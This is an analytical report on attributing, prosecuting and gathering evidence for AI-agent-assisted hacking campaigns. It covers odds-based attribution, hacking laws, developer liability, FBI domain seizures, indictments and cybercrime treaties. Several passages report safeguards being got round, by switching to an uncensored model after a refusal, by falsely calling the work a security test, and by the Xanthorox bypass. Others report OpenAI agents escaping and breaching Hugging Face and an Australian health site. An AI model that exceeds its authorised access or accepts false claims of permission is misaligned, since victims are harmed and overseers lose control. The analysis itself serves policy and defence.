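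Working hours that match China's are far from proof of who was responsible. China shares its single time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, among other places, and a careful operator elsewhere could schedule the work to look Chinese. The hours are some evidence of location but very little evidence of a sponsor, because criminals in China may also keep office hours. To identify the person using the server, investigators would need the rental company's customer records or a slip by the operator.

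The targets are stronger evidence of a state, since an intelligence service has an obvious interest in what CIA analysts are studying. Dakota Cary, who researches Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, told the *New York Times* that China's security services keep long target lists that include well-defended agencies. The Agriculture Department's system for paying farmers is a less obvious choice for a spy. Officials and researchers said it was unusual for Chinese operators to succeed in so many break-ins at once. That could count against the attribution, or AI may have changed how Chinese operators work. The officials favour the second explanation, which is plausible, but accepting it means that past Chinese behaviour is no longer a close guide to attribution.

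The officials have not said whether the hackers work for the Ministry of State Security, the military or one of the contractors that both hire. Criminal charges and sanctions against the hackers would need that detail, though a public accusation might not.

### How far a clue should move an estimate

Common tools are weak evidence for attribution, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agency initially estimates a 40% chance that an intrusion is state-linked and a 60% chance that it is ordinary crime. It then learns that the operator used DeepSeek. If 80% of state-linked operators and 75% of criminals use DeepSeek, the chance that the intrusion is state-linked rises only to about 42%.

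In a hypothetical set of 1,000 intrusions like this one, 400 are state-linked, and 320 of those involve DeepSeek. The other 600 are criminal, and 450 of those involve DeepSeek. Of the 770 intrusions that involve DeepSeek, 320, or about 42%, are therefore state-linked. Discovering that an intruder used DeepSeek raises the estimated probability of a state link by less than two percentage points from the initial 40%.

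Now suppose investigators recover a list of the files the operator was looking for, and it consists of diplomatic papers with no resale value. If such a list turns up in 90% of state-linked cases and 10% of criminal ones, it would appear in 288 of the 320 state-linked cases and 45 of the 450 criminal cases. The chance of a state link is now 288 out of 333, or about 86%.

The same sum is quicker with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

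$$\frac{0.40}{0.60}\times\frac{0.80}{0.75}\times 9 = 6.4$$

Odds of 6.4 to 1 again equal a probability of about 86%. A clue's value depends on the ratio between how often it appears in one kind of case and how often it appears in the other. DeepSeek can be extremely common among state hackers and still be nearly useless for identifying them if it is almost as common among criminals.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. An agency that began at 10% would end up at about 52% with the same evidence. Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same file and disagree about whether to accuse anyone.

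The method also assumes that the clues are independent. If someone found a second copy of the target list and counted it as a new clue of equal strength, the estimate would rise from 86% to 98% without any new information. A similar error can occur when a security company, a newspaper and an official all rely on the same server as evidence.

An agency might reasonably issue a private warning based on an attribution with 86% accuracy. If it publicly blamed a state in all 333 cases, it would be wrong in 45, or about one in seven, and no court should convict anyone on evidence with that error rate.

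### Finding the model

The best evidence of which model was used is usually on the operator's systems. An agent framework needs settings that specify which model to contact, and in the South Korean case those settings identified DeepSeek. The victim's network rarely contains comparable evidence, because a command looks much the same whichever model generated it.

An exception arises when the agent runs on a machine inside the victim's network. Security Arsenal advises defenders to look for servers that keep contacting the addresses of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek without a business reason. If a file server does this, investigators can tell from the address which provider to ask. These connections may not exist if the operator uses a reseller or runs the weights on private hardware.

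Operators also combine models and switch between them. Talos saw one operator drop a model that refused a request and switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task. In the Hong Kong case, Deepwatch describes a "split-model" setup in which DeepSeek-v4-pro did the reasoning and Claude Code carried out the commands. Claude Code is a program rather than a model, so the setup may have paired a Chinese model with an American program and involved no American model.

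Even when a provider has logs, the name on the account may belong to another victim. SpyCloud's *Cybercrime Security Research* describes two new malware families that steal the access keys and login tokens that AI coding tools store on developers' computers. The logs can still show what the operator asked for, and possibly the IP address the requests came from.

### Are Chinese models harder to trace?

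Kang Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that attacks with Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than attacks with models from Anthropic or OpenAI, because the Chinese companies do not report criminal misuse of their products. Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks AI could change who can "see" the attacker.

Anthropic noticed the GTG-1002 campaign in its own logs, closed the accounts and told victims while it was under way. OpenAI disabled an account that it linked to the operator in Zhuhai, and Unit 42 reported no similar step by DeepSeek. Dream could not determine which model was used in the Taiwan intrusion that Lee discusses. Taiwan's digital ministry has confirmed that AI agents attacked government agencies but did not name a source.

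However, the argument conflates downloaded models with those run on a company's own servers. The developer of an open-weight model, whether American or Chinese, has nothing to report about downloaded copies. DeepSeek has also been silent about customers on its own servers, but it may well have logs of their activity and may share them with the Chinese police. The absence of public reports shows only that foreign investigators do not hear about an attacker whom others may see.

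An American provider's cooperation does not settle who the operator is either, because hackers can open accounts under false names, buy access through resellers or use stolen keys. The provider may then understand the attack in great detail but have little idea who is behind it.

Some of the best-documented cases also involve DeepSeek. In the South Korea, Zhuhai and Hong Kong cases, and in the Vapor Panda case, investigators recovered logs that the attackers had carelessly left behind, which gave them evidence the developer had not provided. Investigators cannot rely on attackers making such mistakes, and nobody knows what share of attacks these cases represent.

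One of Lee's own examples suggests that investigators can trace a hacking group through ordinary investigation, without a developer's report, but slowly. In August 2026 the US Justice Department exposed a group that the FBI calls QTFY, which American investigators had traced to a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. QTFY had been active for eight years, since May 2018, and used a scanning system that human engineers had built years before anyone gave such work to an AI agent.

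Lee's argument is therefore strongest on early warning and on identifying the model. An American provider can sometimes interrupt an operation that investigators would otherwise learn about only from its victims. The argument is weaker on identifying the operator and the sponsor, because a provider's logs seldom contain a real name or a government's orders. A fairer test would compare how long investigators took to identify operators who used each kind of model, but too few cases have been solved to do this yet.

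### When to name a state

China has denied or disclaimed involvement in these cases. After the reports about the CIA and FBI systems, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called for international rules on AI and hacking and objected to "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China". In the calculation above, a denial has a ratio close to one because China would presumably issue it whether or not its services were responsible, so it should barely change the estimate.

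Outsiders cannot check most of the American case. YAC News notes that no US agency has publicly blamed China for the three breaches. The FBI has not made a public statement about the break-in at its own database. Outsiders have only the word of unnamed officials, a general description of their evidence and SpyCloud's work on one server.

Governments can strengthen an attribution by making it jointly and naming a company. On 8 October, ten agencies from seven countries signed the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). The advisory says that Integrity Technology Group enabled the hackers, and it lists software flaws that they exploited. Ten signatures do not mean ten independent investigations, since allies share intelligence and may be repeating one another. But each agency has put its reputation behind the accusation, and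 naming a company gives prosecutors and sanctions officials a specific target.

The main argument for naming a state early is that it lets potential victims judge whether they are likely targets. A foreign ministry will treat a warning about Chinese espionage differently from one about extortion. Early naming also helps allies coordinate a response while they are still paying attention to the intrusion, and it makes the accused government answer questions before public interest fades.

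However, an accusation may reveal how the government knows, and it leads the operators to abandon servers that investigators were secretly watching. It also creates pressure to retaliate before the evidence is firm. When hackers use AI agents, the early evidence may be especially poor, because investigators first find a tool name and a popular model.

The QTFY case shows how haste can damage a largely sound accusation. On 26 August, the FBI said that the hackers had gained access to the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026). Within days, the Justice Department corrected its announcement to say that the group's tools had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but not breached them. The correction left the accusation against the contractor in place, but it gave the Chinese embassy an opening to repeat its complaint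 about smears.

Governments and companies can publish technical details of an attack before they name its sponsor. Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks described a campaign that had compromised at least 70 organisations in 37 countries and tied it only to "an Asian country". The FBI's two Artex notices also give defenders technical signs to look for without blaming a state for the government breaches. This order seems better for attacks that can gain privileged access in under three hours, because defenders need the addresses and fingerprints immediately, while a few more weeks of work on the sponsor does them little harm. Anonymous briefings undercut this approach because they make the accusation public but keep the evidence secret, and no agency is responsible for correcting a mistake.

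## Criminal charges and the seizure of infrastructure

A government that has identified an operator or a server can file criminal charges, seize the infrastructure, or both, without help from the operator's home country. Prosecutors may charge someone who has never been in their country, and a court can order companies under its jurisdiction to cut off a foreign hacker. Arresting the hacker is much harder. Disagreement about indictments is mostly over their value when nobody goes to prison.

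### How hacking laws apply across borders

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), published in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Intentionally causing damage by sending a program or command is a separate crime, and damage means any impairment of data or systems. A hacker who copies a hospital's patient records commits the first crime, and one who also locks the records and demands a ransom commits the second and extortion too.

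The CFAA covers "protected computers", which in practice means almost anything connected to the internet. In 2001 Congress extended the definition to computers outside the United States that affect American commerce or communications. *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, a Justice Department manual, describes two situations that the old wording had handled badly: an attacker in the United States hacking a system abroad, and a foreigner passing through American machines on the way from one foreign country to another. An operator in China who attacked a bank in Seoul through a rented server in Virginia would therefore probably break American law as well as South Korean law.

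The CFAA also punishes attempts and conspiracies. Attempt charges matter because AI agents fail so often. Storm-0940's 151,000 failed password guesses, for example, could all support a charge. Prosecutors can use conspiracy to charge a manager who ordered an intrusion but did none of the hacking.

The maximum sentence for simple unauthorised access is one year for a first offence. It rises to five if the hacker acted for financial gain, was furthering another crime or took information worth more than $5,000. Intentional damage carries a maximum of ten years if it affects ten or more protected computers within a year. An AI agent that changes credentials in one organisation after another could affect that many computers within hours.

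British law is similar. A person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. Under section 4 of the Computer Misuse Act, *Territorial scope of offences under this Act*, the accused can have been anywhere, provided the case has a "significant link" with the country. According to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, a target there is enough to establish the link, and a server there that carried the traffic may be enough too. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for basic unauthorised access and life for an attack that seriously endangers human welfare or national security.

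The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies but not by foreign ones, so acting on a foreign government's orders is not a defence under the law. A foreign officer might claim immunity for official acts, but would first have to appear in court.

### When the agent chooses the target

Using an AI agent does not change the offence and seldom changes who committed it. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that if software acts for a criminal, prosecutors can charge the people behind the scheme.

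In Britain, it would be no defence for an operator to say that the agent picked the victim, as the model did in the Zhuhai case. The CPS advises that a hacker's intent need not concern any particular program or data. Parliament wrote the offence to include someone who breaks in without a clear idea of what they will find, which describes a person who tells an agent to look for vulnerable systems.

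AI may even make intent easier to prove. The operators of the Taiwan intrusion, for example, told their models that the work was a routine security test. A false claim of permission, recorded in the operator's own words, is good evidence that the operator knew they needed permission.

Accidental intrusions are harder to prosecute. Suppose a tester has permission to attack company A, and the tester's agent follows a connection into company B. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The CPS likewise says that recklessness is not enough for the basic access offence, so the tester is probably not guilty of it, however careless the set-up was. A malicious operator could also claim that an intrusion was accidental, but that would be hard to believe if the agent's target files listed foreign ministries on several continents.

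Prosecutors also cannot charge a lone operator running eight agents with conspiracy, because a conspiracy needs an agreement between at least two people and a model is not a person in law. They can still charge the intrusion itself or an attempt, but they lose a charge they often use against hacking companies.

### The author of an agent framework

The CFAA has no general ban on making hacking tools. It forbids trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, but to convict a programmer, prosecutors usually have to show that the person deliberately helped someone else commit a crime. In one such case, Taylor Huddleston, an American who sold a remote-control program called NanoCore on a hacking forum, pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and received a 33-month sentence in 2018.

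Many other countries have a specific offence that follows Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. The article, headed "misuse of devices", covers producing, selling or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for hacking. The person must act intentionally and without right, and must intend someone to use the program for a crime. The article does not impose liability for tools meant for authorised testing or for protecting computers. Governments can opt out of most of the article, and China is not a party to the treaty.

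Britain goes further than the treaty requires. Under section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool intending it for use in hacking, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. Suspicion alone does not count as belief. The CPS tells prosecutors to consider whether the developer built the tool solely for crime, how widely people use it legitimately, and whether the developer posted it openly or limited it to vetted professionals.

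The results of these tests are mixed for Artex. Li Puhua, whom press reports identify as the developer, offered it for penetration testing. Silas Cutler of the security company Censys said that authorised testers run many of the installations his team found, according to Сизов (2026) in *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті*. But Li posted the code where anyone could download it, and the FBI says criminals were using it by August.

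The case depends on what Li knew between August and October. CrowdStrike published its findings on the South Korean attacks on 7 October, and Li withdrew the code the next day. *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere* (Cox, 2026) quotes a statement in which Li called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026) adds that Li disclaimed responsibility for anyone's unlawful conduct without mentioning the banks. A disclaimer would not protect Li if investigators found messages in which Li helped a user break into a bank. Without such evidence, the public record does not show intent and probably does not show belief.

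British prosecutors would also have trouble with jurisdiction. Section 5 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* extends the tools offence to British nationals who act abroad, if their conduct is also a crime there. Li is Chinese, so prosecutors would need another link to Britain. They could argue, for example, that Li supplied the program to people who downloaded it in Britain.

People who repost Artex today are in a weaker position than Li was in August, because the FBI's warning makes it hard for them to claim that they had never heard of the misuse. Cox spoke to several who were offering the code to anyone, and titled a newsletter with one person's refusal, *I'm not going to remove the repository*. People who repost the code could still argue that most downloaders test their own networks, and nobody has published figures that would settle this. Even if they were convicted, hackers could still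 use similar frameworks, such as CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI.

The seller of a paid version, which the FBI says exists as ARTEX PRO, is easier to charge. Customer records, payments and perhaps support requests can prove what the seller knew. A seller who asks every buyer for proof of permission to test has a decent defence, but one who sells to anonymous buyers after the bank attacks, and then helps them when an intrusion stalls, has almost none. In a British case that the CPS summarises, a teenager named Mudd wrote and sold a program for flooding websites with traffic. Users directed about 1.7 million attacks with it. He received a 21-month sentence after an appeal, though he had also carried out attacks himself.

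Calling a product a testing tool offers little protection when other evidence suggests it was meant for crime. The Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon sold software called the "Automated Penetration Testing Platform", which could send phishing emails and clone victims' websites, according to the Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*. Legitimate testers also send fake phishing emails, but with the client's consent. i-Soon's customers were mostly Chinese security agencies, and its own staff allegedly hacked people without consent.

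### The model developer

By the same reasoning, the case against a company that trained the model is much weaker. A very large number of people use DeepSeek's models lawfully to write essays and business software, so no prosecutor could plausibly call the models designed primarily for hacking. The developer of an open-weight model also does not know who is operating it. Poor guardrails, such as those of GLM-5.3, which refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, suggest carelessness, but the access offences require more than carelessness.

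The CFAA also lets victims bring civil suits against hackers, but it expressly rules out suits under the Act for negligent design of software. A hospital seeking damages from a model developer for negligent design would have to sue under another law.

A company that hosts its own model is more exposed to prosecution. If police or researchers gave it a hacker's account name and it kept serving that customer, its help would start to look deliberate. The makers of Xanthorox, who bypassed other companies' guardrails and sold the result to criminals, are even more exposed, and are more like sellers of hacking tools than like DeepSeek.

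American lawyers have argued about developers' liability mostly because of intrusions with no criminal operator, especially the OpenAI models' escape and attack on Hugging Face in July. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the incident reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present law. Ohm's comparison shows that the conduct was serious, but it assumes a human intent that was absent in the real case.

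Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks that the companies lose this defence after the third or fourth incident, because by then they know what their agents can do. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti argues similarly that the owner of a tiger is responsible for locking the cage. Both arguments establish awareness of a risk, which could support a negligence claim or a charge of recklessness where one exists. But knowing that an agent might break into some computer is different from intending it to break into a particular one.

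Governments have begun to look for other routes. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the CFAA to "AI agent operators" (Mills, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, 2026). Mills also describes a breach of an Australian government health website by OpenAI's agents. For Australia, this was an intrusion by a foreign-developed model. The developer has a known address and plenty of money, but a prosecutor would still struggle to prove intent. The Artex attackers' intent is fairly plain, but nobody has them in custody.

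### How the FBI seized QTFY's domains

Seizing infrastructure avoids many of these problems because the government has to prove what the infrastructure was used for but does not have to convict anyone. A clear example is the operation against QTFY, the hacking group that American investigators traced to a Nanjing company.

The company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, employed former soldiers and used their contacts to win work, according to *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the American military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF). The group also bought and sold access to victims' networks on a freelance market. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* mentions customers outside the Chinese government, whom the FBI did not identify.

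QTFY had two main tools. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and could attack them with more than 200 ready-made exploits. On one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks. QTRouter hid the hackers' location by routing their traffic through hacked home devices, rented servers and commercial relay services, so that an attack from China could appear to come from a house near the victim.

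Both tools depended on a few domain names, which computers look up to find a server's current numerical address. QScan's machines collected tasks and returned results through servers at some of these domains, and QTRouter's devices logged in through others. QTFY's programmers had written the names into the software itself. This let the group move to a new server by updating the address behind a name, without changing the software. It also let anyone who took over a name decide where the software connected.

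The investigation took years. The Record reports that the FBI examined an attempt to break into NASA in 2019 and traced the addresses to places and email accounts in China. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the American network company Lumen, which had been tracking the group for about 18 months, began working with the FBI about a year before the seizure.

To seize a domain, an FBI agent first swears an affidavit, a written statement of the evidence. A Justice Department affidavit from another 2026 case identifies the domain, its registration date and the Japanese company that registered it. A judge then decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the domain was used for a crime. In the QTFY case, a federal court in southern California unsealed the documents (Paganini, 2026, *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*).

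The legal basis for seizing infrastructure is forfeiture. Under the CFAA, nobody has a property right in things used to commit a violation, so the government can take them before it has convicted or even named a defendant. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Warrant to Seize Property Subject to Forfeiture* (2024), a short form, the judge finds probable cause and orders officers to seize two domains by a set date.

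Under a typical order published by the Justice Department, the final step is to redirect the seized names to domains that the FBI controls, where visitors see a seizure notice. The three names in the QTFY case ended in .com, .org and .xyz. American organisations run the master registers for all three endings, so an American court could enforce the change without asking China. It could not have done this if the names had used a Chinese ending such as .cn.

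Copies of QScan and QTRouter that looked up the old domain names could no longer find their servers. CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* reports that both stopped working. The group kept its staff, its clients and presumably its database, which held nearly ten years of scanning results. It had changed domains before, moving QScan to a new one in December 2025. This time it would have to get altered software onto its machines without the channel it had lost.

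### Why Artex has no equivalent weak point

Each Artex operator installs and controls a separate copy, and there is no central server, so seizing one operator's server stops only that operator. This can still be worth doing, since Vapor Panda used a single controller against organisations in many countries. But police would need evidence about each machine, because some belong to lawful testers, as well as help from hosting companies and governments in many countries.

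American courts have also let the FBI remove malicious software remotely. In one operation, the Justice Department and the FBI deleted Chinese spying software called PlugX from more than 4,200 American computers. In another, against a network of routers that Russian military intelligence had hacked, the Justice Department says it neutralised only "the U.S. portion". These precedents are a poor fit for Artex because the owners of the infected computers were victims who would want the software removed, while an Artex console usually belongs to the person who installed it.

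Artex users depend on a few shared suppliers. Many pay a model provider or reseller and rent servers. If ARTEX PRO checks its licences with the seller's server, seizing that server might disable every paid copy, but the free versions would keep running.

### Did earlier seizures work?

The United States had disrupted two other Chinese botnets in the three years before it acted against QTFY. A botnet is a network of hacked devices that someone else controls. In December 2023 the FBI removed the KV botnet from hundreds of American office and home routers and took steps to prevent reinfection, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. Chinese hackers had used the botnet to hide intrusions into critical infrastructure.

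In September 2024, the FBI carried out a larger operation, against a botnet of more than 200,000 devices. Hackers known as Flax Typhoon, who worked for the Beijing company Integrity Technology Group, had infected the devices. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* recounts that the hackers tried to stop the FBI while it was taking over the network, but failed. They lost the botnet, but in October 2026 agencies from seven countries again accused Integrity of enabling hackers.

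*China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) reports Lumen's finding that JDY, a sister network of the KV botnet, has more than doubled in size since late 2023. It describes a cycle in which the United States finds a network, disrupts it and waits for China to rebuild. JDY's growth shows that a group with a spare network can recover without building a new one. The growth does not prove that the KV operation was useless, because JDY might have grown anyway and the hackers might have done more damage with both networks than with one.

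A seizure achieves much less when the network has already run for years. The KV botnet had been active for at least 22 months and Integrity's for 52. If rebuilding took six months (an invented figure), the KV botnet's operators would have lost 6 of 28 months, or about 21% of their working time, and Integrity's hackers 6 of 58, or about 10%. If investigators had found either network after six months, the loss would have been 50%. Earlier detection would therefore make seizures much more effective, even if rebuilding took no longer. AI coding tools probably make them less effective by shortening the rebuilding.

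Seizures still seem worthwhile, because obtaining a domain warrant takes little work compared with the years of investigation behind it, and much of that investigation is useful for warning victims anyway. But seizures are a poor way to stop a well-funded customer such as the Ministry of State Security from hacking.

### Charging people who will probably never be arrested

In March 2025 American prosecutors announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals. They included eight employees of i-Soon, two officers of the Ministry of Public Security (which runs China's police) and members of the hacking group APT27. TechRepublic's *DoJ Busts Alleged Global Hacking-for-Hire Network* reported that all 12 were at large.

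The i-Soon indictment describes how a state-linked contractor earns its money. The company allegedly worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries and charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. It sometimes hacked on request and sometimes on its own initiative, hoping to find a buyer afterwards. Prosecutors charged the ten defendants with conspiracy to hack computers, which carries up to five years in prison, and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20. The longer maximum sentence helps explain why prosecutors add fraud charges to hacking cases when they can.

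Officials presented exposure as a goal in itself. Sue Bai, who then led the Justice Department's National Security Division, spoke of "exposing" the government agents who directed the attacks and the companies that carried them out. An indictment sets out detailed allegations that a press statement would leave vague, and it can support sanctions. On the day prosecutors charged seven members of another group, APT31, the Treasury sanctioned two of them, according to the Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*. Charges also leave defendants at risk of arrest for decades, which a 28-year-old hacker would have to consider before attending a conference in Europe or taking a job with a foreign company.

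Critics can reply that this matters little to people who live in China and work for its government. The court never tests the evidence, the defendants learn something about how investigators identified them, and other governments may respond by charging American intelligence staff. Years of indictments without an arrest may even lead hackers to think the work is safe.

The objection is most persuasive for officers of a state agency, whose careers do not depend on foreign travel or foreign customers. Contractors have more to lose, because a public indictment can frighten off banks, commercial clients and recruits. But their government clients can hire other contractors. The American advisory on QTFY lists the organisations with which the Nanjing company had business relationships in June 2026, 15 months after the indictment of i-Soon's leaders. One was Unit 9086 of the Ministry of State Security,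 which had signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. The record does not show that the unit changed supplier because of the charges, and it may have used both companies for years.

An indictment without an arrest seems useful as a detailed public accusation and a long-term restriction on a few people's lives. There is much less evidence for the acting New York prosecutor's claim that the i-Soon charges would "help stop" these hackers.

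### Charges over AI-run intrusions

The public record up to early December 2026 contains no charges against an operator for an intrusion carried out largely by AI agents, including the attacks with Artex, the Taiwan intrusion and the GTG-1002 campaign. After the QTFY seizure, the attorney general promised in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that state-sponsored hackers would be "stopped and prosecuted", but published accounts of the seizure mention no arrests, and QTFY's scanning system predates AI agents.

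Courts have dealt with smaller uses of AI. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave Ryuki Hayashi a suspended three-year sentence for creating malicious software with the help of generative AI. Making such software is a crime in Japan, so prosecutors did not have to identify a victim, and his use of AI was no defence. Uren reports that in September 2026 Australian police arrested two alleged members of the group TeamPCP and charged them over attacks on several software projects, including LiteLLM, which programmers use to connect their applications to AI models. In that case AI software was the target, and police could arrest the suspects because they lived near Perth.

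The delay since the Artex attacks is unsurprising, because investigators needed years to build the i-Soon and QTFY cases and the attacks on South Korean banks are about two months old. South Korea may well bring the first charges, since its police opened an investigation within days and CrowdStrike has given them a possible suspect in Guangdong. The police would have to confirm that lead first.

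## Obtaining evidence and suspects from other countries

Most of the records that could identify the attacker in the South Korean bank case are outside South Korea. The attacker used models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, in China, and from xAI, the American maker of Grok. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that one of the attacker's servers had a Hong Kong address and that a session log contained a Telegram username. The attacker reportedly asked Claude to help find Korean Telegram groups that trade in stolen data, although "Claude" here may refer to Claude Code running on another company's model.

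Police in Seoul would want prompts, account details and payment records from the model providers, and the customer's name and a copy of the disk from the server company. Published reports do not show which of these they have requested, but any request has to go through roughly the same steps.

### Stopping the records from disappearing

The most urgent step is preservation, in which a company keeps a copy of particular records without yet handing them over. Coker dates the start of the campaign to late September. If a model provider deleted prompts after 30 days (a hypothetical figure), the earliest ones would be gone by late October, long before a formal request for them could succeed.

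The Budapest Convention requires its parties to preserve data quickly at one another's request, for at least 60 days, so that the requesting country has time to formally request the data itself. Each party must also keep a contact point open at all hours as part of the 24/7 network, so an officer in one country can ask another to start preserving data even at night. If the preserved records show that the traffic came through a third country, the government holding them must promptly give the requesting country enough data to identify the next provider in the chain.

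South Korea cannot insist on any of this because it has not joined the Convention on Cybercrime. The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties, including Japan and the United States, and names South Korea among 13 countries invited to join. South Korea received its invitation in June 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerating Preparations for Joining the Cybercrime Convention* attributes the delay to South Korea's criminal procedure law, which did not provide for the preservation requests that members must offer. The ruling party introduced a bill to add them in October 2025, but South Korea had still not joined by July 2026.

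South Korean police can still ask American agencies for help through Interpol, through a similar network that the G7 countries run, or by calling officers they know. American law requires a provider to preserve records for 90 days when an American agency asks, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. So if the FBI wanted to help, it could have xAI preserve an account's records within a day.

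### Mutual legal assistance

To obtain the preserved records, South Korean prosecutors write a request that sets out the facts, the suspected offence, the records they want and why those records matter. South Korea's justice ministry sends it, with a translation, to the US Justice Department office that handles foreign requests. Officials there may return it for more detail. If they accept it, an American prosecutor takes it to court. A modest justification is enough for account details, but prompts would normally require a search warrant, so a request for them has to show probable cause under American law. The company then gives the records to American officials, who forward them to Seoul.

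In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found that replies to requests for evidence from other countries normally took six to 24 months. One reply often leads to another request. If DeepSeek's records named only a reseller, and the reseller's records named only a payment company in a third country, three successive requests at six months each would take 18 months.

### Going directly to the provider

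Police can try to avoid the delay by asking the company directly. American law lets providers voluntarily give foreign police account and payment records, but generally forbids doing the same with the contents of customers' communications. A cautious company will treat prompts as contents. Companies can also warn governments on their own initiative, as Anthropic did about GTG-1002.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, gave foreign police a faster way to obtain the contents of communications. It allows the United States to make agreements that let police in a trusted country send their own orders directly to American providers, with no American judge involved. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. These agreements remove the American ban on disclosure, but any duty to comply with an order comes from the issuing country's law.

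The British agreement covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The maximum for basic unauthorised access in Britain is two years, so police would have to be investigating something more serious, such as hacking to commit fraud. British police could use the agreement to get an American provider's records on a hacker in Guangdong, but they cannot use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States.

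Since 18 August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let an authority in one member state order a provider in another to hand over data. Foreign companies that serve EU customers must appoint a representative to receive these orders. The rules clearly cover server companies, but they may not cover every model provider, because they cover services that process customers' data only if storage is a defining part of the service. If an EU order demands prompts that American law forbids an American provider to disclose, the provider can object and a European court decides.

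The table compares these routes with the intrusions in the FBI's November alert.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Intruder goes from first targeting to administrator-level control | Under 3 hours |
| Provider answers an EU emergency order | 8 hours |
| Provider answers an ordinary EU order | 10 days |
| Foreign state answers a mutual legal assistance request | Commonly 6 to 24 months |

Even the eight-hour reply would arrive after the intruder had gained control. It could still help the next victim, for example if the prompts contained a list of targets. But the emergency procedure covers threats to life or physical safety, so an attack on a hospital could qualify, while the theft of bank customers' details probably would not.

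### Three treaties

The Budapest Convention is the only one of the three main cybercrime agreements in force. Its Second Additional Protocol would let police order account details directly from a provider in another member country. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* shows 52 signatures and four ratifications, by Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica. It needs five. (The leaflet with the count of 82 parties says three, but it leaves out Costa Rica, which ratified in April 2026.)

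A fifth ratification would bring the Protocol into force about three months later, but only among the countries that had ratified it. The United States has signed without ratifying, and China cannot join because it is not a party to the Budapest Convention. The Protocol would therefore give Japanese police no new power over any of the model developers in the Artex cases. Police would also still have to use the slower procedures to obtain prompts, except in emergencies.

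The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually matter more for Chinese models because China has signed it. The convention had 96 signatures and three ratifications as of 4 December (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification (UN Treaty Collection, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The EU decided in June 2026 to join, but its own ratification does not count towards the 40.

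After the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, GI-TOC, a research group that studies organised crime, thought 40 ratifications should not take long. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *From Budapest to Hanoi*, had expected them to take several years. There were three in the first 13 months, which suggests that the slower forecast was right.

| | Budapest Convention | Second Additional Protocol | UN Convention |
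|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes, with 82 parties in July 2026 | No, 4 of 5 ratifications | No, 3 of 40 ratifications |
| United States | Party | Signed | Not signed |
| China | Not a party | Not eligible | Signed |
| Main duties | Preserve, search for and hand over data; extradite for hacking | Allow direct orders for account details; act fast in emergencies | Much the same as Budapest |
| Crimes for which states must share evidence | Any crime with electronic evidence | Any crime with electronic evidence | The treaty's own offences, and crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
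| Main grounds for refusal | Political offence; harm to sovereignty, security or other essential interests | A state can opt out of direct orders to providers | Harm to sovereignty or security; conduct is not a crime at home; likely persecution |

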